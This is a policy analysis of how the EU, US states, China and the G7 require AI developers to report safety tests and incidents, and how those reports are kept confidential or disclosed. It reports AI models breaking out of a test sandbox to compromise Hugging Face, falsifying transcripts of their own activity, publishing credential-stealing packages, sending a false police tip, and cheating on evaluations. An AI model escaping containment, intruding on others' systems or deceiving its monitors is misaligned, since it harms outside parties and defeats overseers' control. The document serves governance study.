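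The technical document TC260-003, from February 2024, sets out what an assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

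These numbers make the Chinese assessment easier to check than a Western safety framework, in which the company chooses its own tests and pass marks. But most of the 31 risks concern what a model says to ordinary users, so a model could pass comfortably and still give an expert substantial help with a biological weapon.

Article 19 of China's generative AI Measures lets the authorities inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Officials who receive this information must keep trade secrets confidential. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, such as those that only use it internally.

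### The G7's voluntary reports

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework through which companies can describe how they apply it. They answer a common questionnaire in seven parts:

- how they identify and evaluate risks
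- how they manage risks and information security
- what they report publicly about their advanced systems
- how they govern themselves and handle incidents
- how they label AI-generated content and trace its origin
- what they invest in safety research
- how their work serves wider human interests.

The OECD publishes companies' answers to its questions, so readers can compare companies question by question. California's law does not guarantee this. The OECD's questions concern the organisation as a whole, so a company can answer all of them without giving a test result for any particular model. It faces no penalty for a vague answer or for not taking part.

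## Do the duties cover incidents and unreleased models?

Safety frameworks and Model Reports mostly describe what a company expects from its models. When a model causes serious harm, the company may also have to report it to the authorities. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and it was unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report this. EU law covers several kinds of harm but may not apply to models that are never released. California's law covers unreleased models, but in most cases it requires a report only after someone has been hurt.

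### What an EU incident report must contain

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The article does not specify which information is relevant or how long a delay may be. Commitment 9 of the Code does both. Under Measure 9.2, a company reports:

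1. when the incident began and ended
2. what harm it caused, and to whom
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. what material is available on the model's part in it
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around
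9. related patterns from its monitoring after release, such as data on near misses.

The company answers to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know. The first report needs only items 1 to 7, because finding the root cause can take weeks. The deadline for that report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
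|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. The deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, probably because an attack can spread to new victims and the authorities may still be able to contain it.

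The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an incident is resolved only when the company has stopped the immediate harm, repaired it where possible, and assessed and mitigated the related systemic risks.

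The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that signatories must look for incidents in outside sources, such as media reports and incident databases, and give users and downstream developers a clear way to report problems. The Commission has published a template for the reports, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says shows concretely what accountability means under the Act.

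### Deadlines and contents in the US states

California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to the statute's text on the legal website Counsel Stack. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

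Suppose a company learns on 5 May 2027 that its model took part in a serious cyberattack. If it has signed the Code, it would have to send the AI Office a first report by 10 May and an update by 7 June. If it resolved the incident on 1 July, the final report would be due by 30 August. Reports would also be due in New York and Illinois by 8 May and in California by 20 May, but only if the attack met their definition of a critical safety incident.

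It might well not. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the three states define the term identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The categories are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage)
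- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

A foreign government could steal the weights of an American company's best model without the company having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt. The Code, by contrast, would require the company to report the theft within five days.

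California also requires far less information. According to *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the report need only contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to, and the act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation.

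### The gap before release

Most of the documents covered so far are due only when a company releases a model. But developers test unfinished models on dangerous tasks, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. Their staff may also use a model for months before customers can, and some models are never released.

The main argument against covering models that a company uses only in-house is based on the AI Act's definitions. These exclude models used only for research and development before release. They also make a company a provider only once it offers a model in the EU, as Zhang Ying notes in an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). On this reading, a company does not have to report incidents involving a model it never offers to anyone.

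The Act also has a general exemption for research, testing and development of models before release. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and that it is unclear how this applies when a company plans a contained laboratory test but the model escapes and has real-world effects.

The best arguments that the duties cover unreleased models come from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. Recital 115 requires a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The word "development" would have little effect if the duty began only at release. Recital 97 supports both readings. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be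 subject to the relevant obligations.

The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can begin during training, which is another reason to think the Act covers unreleased models. The Code also covers a company's own use of its models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that companies cannot assume that an in-house model falls outside the Act.

Only the Court of Justice can settle whether the duties cover unreleased models. The case for coverage is good for a model on its way to the EU market, but much weaker for one that a company will never release and runs only outside the EU. Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it, and the definitions are in the articles. The purpose of incident reporting favours coverage in both situations, because a regulator needs to know about a dangerous model whether or not it is for sale.

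### California's summaries of internal use

California has one regular requirement that does not depend on a model's release. Every three months, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They may choose another reasonable schedule if they give it to the Office in writing.

The state could learn from these summaries about a model the public has never heard of. For example, a summary could show that a company lets an unreleased model write most of its code and has assessed whether the model could get around human oversight. The word "any" weakens the requirement. LawAI observes that the state receives summaries only of the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can limit what officials learn by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly. The company's duty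 to follow its published framework, which must cover internal use, limits this freedom somewhat.

The summaries are also too infrequent to serve as a warning. If a company sent one on 30 June and lost control of a model on 10 July, the next would not be due until the end of September. That summary would have to cover the event only if the company had included it in a risk assessment.

### The Hugging Face incident

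OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models left their isolated test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, without instructions from a person to do so. Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The information came out in stages:

- **9 July 2026:** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. The incident was already under way, but the models had not yet compromised Hugging Face.
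- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed a significant breach and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published its own investigation.

OpenAI also notified the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

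Whether EU law required OpenAI to report depends on two points, which *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) analyses. The first is whether this was a "serious incident". The Act's definition lists death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and the Act seems to mean physical property. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models.

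The Commission reads the term more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, and the Code gives signatories five days to report them. Both texts mention a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so they evidently cover some cases in which the model itself causes the breach. Neither text binds a court, but OpenAI signed the Code and relies on it to demonstrate compliance.

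The second question is whether the Act covers the models. The internal model had the broadest confirmed role, and alone it might have fallen outside the Act. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when the models compromised Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report then had to cover every model that played a significant part. This is persuasive, but it makes the duty to report depend on a coincidence. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the internal model, or had released Sol a month later, the case for a mandatory report would have been much weaker.

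So OpenAI probably had to report the incident under the commitments it had signed, but the Act's own wording leaves room for doubt. OpenAI's other reporting decisions reflect the same uncertainty. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on this (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Yet the company did file one after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The wiki takeover does not seem more serious than the RubyGems incident, and as Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, it does not obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

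### Why SB 53 reportedly did not apply

In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July. The models may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was designed to measure hacking skills, so it probably does not count as one meant to bring out deception. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", because an intrusion with limited financial damage is far less serious than 50 deaths.

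Later disclosures strengthened the case that there was deception. Bastians and Herbosch report that about 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of them took part in the attack, and some successfully falsified the transcripts of their own activity. Falsifying a record that the developer relies on for monitoring looks like deception in the ordinary sense. But an incident must also meet the condition on catastrophic risk, and a developer can always argue that it does not. It is also unknown whether the internal model took more than 10^26 operations to train. If it did not, it was not a frontier model, and California only encourages reports on models outside that category.

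The deception category has a more basic flaw. To know whether it must report an incident, a company first has to determine whether the model deceived it and what this implies about future risk, which often takes a long investigation. Even if the incident had qualified, SB 53 would have entitled the state to only a few lines, far less than OpenAI's voluntary technical report contained.

### Should the duty start during development?

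The main argument for an earlier start is earlier warning. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also expect in-house models to be more capable than the public ones and, in some cases, to have fewer safeguards. In the OpenAI case, Huxiu reports, outside investigators found that the company's team had noticed abnormal communications during tests in May, well before the breach, but let the training continue. A regulator might have done nothing with that information, but it could at least have asked what the company was doing about it.

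Voluntary disclosure has been slow. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

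Opponents of an earlier duty can reply that unfinished models misbehave all the time. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If companies had to report every such attempt, they would spend much of their time describing faults that further training would remove, and officials would have to find the few serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. A short reporting deadline can also take engineers away from containing the incident. And if the duty depends on what a company finds in its tests, the company has a reason to test less.

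The other objection is secrecy, because a report on an unreleased model can reveal that the model exists, what it can do and how the company trains it, all of which would interest a competitor. A report can also create legal risks. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent the next incident. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but others can still use the facts in it.

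There are ways to reduce both problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident, and report less urgent events periodically. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends covering near misses and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage candour, which would shield companies from some of the consequences if they report early. LawAI would have California base reporting on events that a company can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, rather than on judgements about risk.

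The burden of reporting is a good reason not to require a report every time a model breaks a rule in a test, but break-ins to another company's systems should be rare enough to report every time. Secrecy is also a less serious objection than it seems, at least in the EU, where the AI Office already receives test results and development plans in Model Reports. A sensible rule would require providers to report promptly whenever a model, released or not, escapes containment or affects outsiders, and to cover other incidents in periodic summaries.

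US federal agencies have moved towards such a rule, but only through voluntary guidance. In October 2026, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face incident easily fits this definition.

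California may change its law. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for advice on extending the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that developers had recently reported. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would need legislation. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in British rules.

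A wider definition and a shorter deadline would not help if the company did not notice the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit that started on detection would not have prevented most of that delay, so LawAI also wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

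## Who may read the full documents, and what keeps them confidential?

Signatories of the Code send the AI Office their framework and Model Reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions in a Model Report. They cannot redact passages to keep information from competitors. Samwald and colleagues set a looser rule for incident reports, which companies may redact where other EU law requires it, for instance to protect a victim's personal data.

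The national security exception covers any national security law that binds the company, including American law. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that three US agencies share responsibility for setting up a classified process for testing advanced models. If the results were classified, a US company might have to remove them from its Model Report. The AI Office would then judge the model without evidence that the US government had.

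A company can give the Office a link if its Model Report is public. Otherwise it uses "a sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office", which the Code does not describe further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has more specific rules for the Commission's own evaluations of models and for proceedings that can end in a fine. Companies submit documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which ties the file to a verified signer. A document counts as received only once the Commission acknowledges it. Registered post and hand delivery are for exceptional circumstances. It isn't clear that these rules also cover the routine filing of a Model Report.

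### What Article 78 protects

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* governs what officials may do with the documents once they have them. It has applied since 2 August 2025, the day the providers' own duties began, according to the EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The confidentiality duty binds the Commission, national authorities and anybody else involved in applying the Act. They must protect:

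- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information.

The list goes well beyond trade secrets. For security reasons, officials would have to protect a description of how testers got past a biological safeguard, even if it were worthless to a competitor. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the duty's purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

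The protection of trade secrets has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) conclude that transparency and secrecy limit each other in the AI Act, and neither takes automatic priority. The Act's text supports this conclusion, but the exception would mostly help someone who already has the information. A whistleblower could use Article 5 as a defence in court, but a researcher could not use it to make the AI Office hand over a report.

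Article 78 also restricts the authorities. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, must have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and must delete data as soon as they no longer need it. The limit on requests matters little for a Model Report, because signatories send it without a request. Under the deletion rule, the Commission could still justify keeping most reports for a long time, because it can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends, and up to ten if steps in its investigation restart the limitation period.

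A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for favouring companies. It argues that regulators must meet a high, undefined standard of strict necessity, while a company can often obstruct access merely by claiming confidentiality. The criticism is weaker for signatories, who have already agreed to send the AI Office everything. It has also been somewhat weaker since July 2026, because in proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can now set a deadline for a company to substantiate its claim for each document or passage, and may treat the information as non-confidential if it fails to do so. No comparable procedure applies to a Model Report that the company has simply filed.

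### Who else can see a Model Report

| Reader | Access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | Relevant information, through the AI Office | They strictly need it for their own supervision |
| Scientific panel | Normally three members for each task | A justified request, secure access and a time limit |
| Experts appointed to evaluate a model | What the evaluation requires | Independence and adequate information security |
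| Regulators outside the EU | Confidential information, where necessary | An agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality |
| Outside lawyers and technical experts of a company facing a fine | Documents in the Commission's case file | Names given in advance and signed terms of disclosure |

No rule requires Model Reports to be sent to national authorities automatically. Article 78's confidentiality rules do not limit the authorities' ability to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, so the AI Office could still alert them to a dangerous model. Stricter rules apply to AI systems used by police, border, immigration and asylum authorities. If a national authority has shared information about such a system in confidence, and disclosing it would endanger security, anyone holding that information must consult the authority and the body using the system before disclosing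 it.

The Commission and member states may share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries. A testing institute that does not regulate anyone, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, might not qualify.

The scientific panel advises the AI Office on enforcement and can alert it to systemic risks. It has up to 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members cannot work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the rapporteur, the panel member who leads a task, can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if at least a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office then weighs the need for the information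 against the provider's need to protect its secrets.

If the Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, usually two, may see the material. The European Commission's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* (2025) limits how long they have access. They must declare how they will use and protect the information, and the Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. This procedure covers information that the Commission has requested for the panel. The rules do not specify whether it also covers a Model Report already in the Office's files, though weaker protection for such a report would make little sense.

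The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It first checks their security arrangements and considers their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object that an expert is unsuitable if it gives reasons. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. Contractors who only develop tests, such as the consortium working on biological threats, must also keep to the confidentiality rules in Article 78 because they help apply the Act, but they have no right to a complete Model Report.

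Companies will probably like the last row of the table least. If the Commission proposes to fine one company, it could put a competitor's Model Report in the case file to show that a stricter threshold was feasible. Because the accused company has a right to defend itself, its outside lawyers and technical experts would normally be able to read the unredacted report, but they are not allowed to show it to their client. If they go to work for a company in the same market within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents. The Commission can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs its importance for the defence.

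### Asking for a Model Report under EU law

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, a right to request documents that EU institutions hold, including those from companies. Article 78 does not remove this right, because it requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the regulation.

A journalist in Berlin could therefore ask the Commission for a Model Report without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It consults the company unless it is clear whether the report should be released, but the company has no veto. If the Commission refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider, and can then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

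Three exceptions matter most:

- **Public security.** The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in the document. It would use this exception for the prompts that defeated a biological safeguard.
- **Commercial interests.** The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires it. A new training method would very likely qualify.
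- **Inspections, investigations and audits.** The same public interest test applies. This exception would be strongest while the Commission was investigating the model.

If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission has to disclose the rest. A journalist who asked about the biology model in the earlier example might get the account of how the company approved the release, but not the jailbreak tests or the description of its security.

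The Commission need not review a document line by line if a general presumption of confidentiality applies. The Court of Justice accepted such presumptions for files on state aid in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), mergers in *Odile Jacob* (2012) and cartels in *EnBW* (2014). It reasoned that public access would undermine the special rules on who may see these files. A requester can still show that the presumption does not fit a particular document, or that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but general appeals to transparency are rarely enough.

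Medicines are treated differently. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the Court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report over the company's objections. The company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm it.

Like a clinical study report, a Model Report contains a company's evidence that its product is safe enough, and the company files it routinely. But once the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, the 2026 rules restrict access to the file much as competition law does. A presumption of confidentiality therefore seems likely during proceedings and harder to justify before them, though the courts have not settled the point.

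Showing an overriding public interest would be difficult. The Court found one in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) because the technical standards at issue form part of EU law and people need to know the law, but a Model Report is not law. The closest case involving AI is *Breyer* (2021), about an EU-funded project to detect lies at borders. The General Court ordered access to some general legal and ethical material but let the authorities protect the developers' commercial information.

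The process can be slow. In December 2025, the researcher Mateus Carvalho used AsktheEU, a website for requests to EU institutions, to seek papers on the drafting of the Code. The Commission extended its deadline to 29 January 2026 and missed it. On 10 February it proposed that he limit the request to 15 documents. Carvalho objected that the limit had no basis in EU law. He listed almost a thousand feedback forms among the documents he wanted, but offered ways to narrow the list. The Commission later sent him 17 attachments across three messages. These papers concerned a public consultation, so a request for a Model Report would probably take longer and yield less.

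### Public-records law in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, the state's Public Records Act does not cover reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use, or reports from employees who raise concerns, so a journalist cannot get these by asking the state. The unredacted framework is also unavailable that way, because the state does not routinely receive it.

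Officials may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they may still share a report if they find such risks. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries of internal use more tightly, to staff with a specific need to know.

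From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on incidents. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because so few companies qualify as frontier developers, particularly if an incident has already been in the news.

New York follows California's approach to incident reports. It exempts them from the state's Freedom of Information Law, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services can share them with other parts of government after considering similar risks. If the office later required companies to send it their full frameworks, it would need to specify whether those were exempt too. Otherwise companies would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially harm them.

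A state exemption does not bind federal agencies, so if California sent an incident report to one, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would apply to that copy. FOIA has its own exemptions for commercial secrets and national security, and in 2026 the federal government relied on both to withhold documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI models.

### The dispute over the US testing framework

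On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to certain advanced models before release. A commentary on the legal website Mondaq attributes the order to the arrival of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The government finished the framework around 1 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported three days later that only participating companies would get the details.

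The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Treasury, in the federal court in Washington (Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026)). Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case, arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public.

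The government at first appeared to cooperate. In mid-September, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that it had released 132 pages, though he called the framework only "very partly" revealed. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. Despite that agreement, the government declined on 30 October to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

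Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of what it withheld. There were 30 records, with 60 pages in total:

| Record | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged deliberations and legal advice |
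| A draft executive order, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority | 7 | Privileged deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The government said it could not separate out and release even part of a record. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of early November.

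The case for withholding the trusted partners' names is much stronger than the case for withholding the entire seven-page framework. The government says it drew the partners from AI companies' confidential customer lists, which are ordinary commercial secrets, and naming them could also tell attackers whom to target. Some details of how agencies test cyber capabilities may need protection too, but describing which models the framework covers or how long a review takes would hardly help attackers.

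In Europe, the public can read the rules but not the full reports. The Code sets out what companies must test and tell the AI Office, so outsiders can at least judge whether the requirements are sensible. In the US dispute, the government has withheld the rules. Withholding them also makes it harder for a company outside the process to prepare for it, and for anyone to check that officials treat competitors equally.

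### Is the regulator's archive a target?

Companies have a reasonable security objection to sending full reports to a regulator. An archive describing the weak points of every signatory's safeguards would be more attractive to a foreign intelligence service than any single Model Report. It would also give attackers another place to steal the information from, however good the companies' own security is.

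In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, an EU regulator, disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders had accessed company documents about COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the documents appeared online a few weeks later, and the agency found that some of those had been altered first. A thief could also alter a stolen Model Report, for instance to make a model look more dangerous than the company had admitted.

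The EU protects the documents with a secure channel, the cybersecurity and deletion duties in Article 78, and restricted access for experts. These safeguards are sensible, but the rules on the Commission's side are vague. The Code requires companies to state which attackers their security should keep out, but Article 78 sets no comparable standard for the archive. If the AI Office published its own security goal and had outsiders test whether it met that goal, companies would have less reason to withhold information. Keeping documents confidential also takes resources. The Brennan Center notes that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency and one of the three bodies responsible for the classified tests.

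The risk of theft is not a strong enough reason to keep the reports from regulators. A Model Report does not contain the model's weights, which are the most valuable thing to steal, and the company has to store the same sensitive information anyway. Without the full report, the Office would have to trust the company's account of its safeguards.

It would be better to keep less in the archive. The Code requires companies to provide "access" to the Model Report and lets the AI Office specify the channel. The Office could therefore read the most dangerous passages, such as any working jailbreaks or detailed biological test answers, on a secure system without keeping a copy. It would need to know that the company had not changed the text afterwards, which it could check using a cryptographic hash of the original file.

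## What may a provider leave out of the public version?

Companies that follow the Code publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports, or in some cases nothing. Under California and New York law, large developers publish the framework itself and a transparency report, but they may redact passages. Redactions let readers see where text is missing and roughly why, which a summary usually doesn't.

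### When the Code requires a summary

Measure 10.2 requires publication "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company first decides whether to publish and how much, because the Code names nobody else to judge what is necessary. The AI Office can object later. The company does not have to file its reasons, although the Office could ask for them if it considers the choice one of the "key decisions" that signatories keep track of.

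A company would find it hard to defend publishing nothing on the grounds that the AI Office already has the full report and a public summary is therefore not necessary to assess anything. The measure exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and this exemption would be pointless if publication were unnecessary for most models anyway. Outsiders can also help assess a risk, for example by pointing out a known flaw in a benchmark the company relied on. A summary that helps people assess a risk can also be necessary, although the Future of Life Institute mentions only summaries needed to reduce risks.

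The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures. The Code sets no minimum content for the summary of a framework. Companies also publish summaries of updates, and posting them on a website is enough. The measure sets no deadline, so a company that releases a model in March could publish the summary in June without clearly violating the measure.

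The company may remove information from the summary either to keep its safety and security measures effective or to protect "sensitive commercial information", a term the Code's glossary does not define. The company doesn't have to mark what it removed or explain why.

A company need not publish anything about a model that is similarly safe or safer. The framework is exempt only if all the company's models qualify. Companies make the safety comparison separately for each risk, but Measure 10.2 does not cover a model that qualifies for biological weapons and not for cyber offence. The sensible reading is that the company must summarise at least the cyber part. Models from before July 2025 can also serve as references without a Model Report, so a company could skip the summary for a new model by comparing it with an old one that never had a summary.

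### Redaction in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a frontier developer redact its published documents only when necessary to comply with federal or state law or to protect public safety, US national security, or the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. For example, it might write that it removed a filter setting to protect public safety. The description can be vaguer if a precise one would reveal the secret. The developer must keep the removed text for five years.

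As in the EU, the company initially decides what to leave out and needs nobody's approval. The attorney general can sue over a document that does not comply, but would first have to obtain the missing text, which the company must keep under the retention rule, because no state body receives it automatically.

New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has nearly the same wording. The version the governor signed in December 2025 was stricter on retention. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a large developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. Suppose a company publishes its framework on 1 March 2027 and offers the model until the end of 2033. Under the original rule, it would have had to keep the full text until the end of 2038. Under the present rule, if its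 five-year retention period runs from publication, the company could delete the removed passages in March 2032, while the model is still in use.

Companies can often avoid the duty to explain a redaction. The risk section of a transparency report consists of summaries, and leaving a detail out of a summary is not redacting it. The duty has more effect on the framework, because the law requires a company to publish the framework it actually follows. If its staff worked from a 90-page framework and it published only 20 pages, the company would struggle to argue that it had redacted nothing. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" makes such omissions even harder to defend.

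### Commercial, protective and hazardous secrets

Companies want to withhold three kinds of information. Commercial secrets, such as a model's architecture, training data and training methods, would help a competitor. Protective secrets, which describe how safeguards and security work, would help someone get past them. Hazardous secrets are test details that would directly help an attacker, such as the correct answers to questions about making a weapon.

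| Kind of secret | Ground for removal in the Code | Ground in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets |
| Protective | Effectiveness of safety and security measures | Cybersecurity; public safety |
| Hazardous | No separate ground | Public safety; national security |

The gap in the Code's column is less serious than it looks. A company can argue that publishing a dangerous answer would defeat the purpose of training the model to refuse the question. The summary also needs only high-level descriptions, so the company never has to include such an answer.

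For commercial secrets, the two US states use a term with a legal definition. In California's general law, a trade secret is information that has independent economic value because it is not generally known to people who could profit from it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has three conditions:

1. The information is not generally known, or readily accessible, to people who normally deal with that kind of information.
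2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The exact mix of a model's training data would normally qualify under both definitions. Its use of a transformer architecture would not, since nearly every competitor's model uses one too. A training method loses its protection once an engineer has explained it at a public conference.

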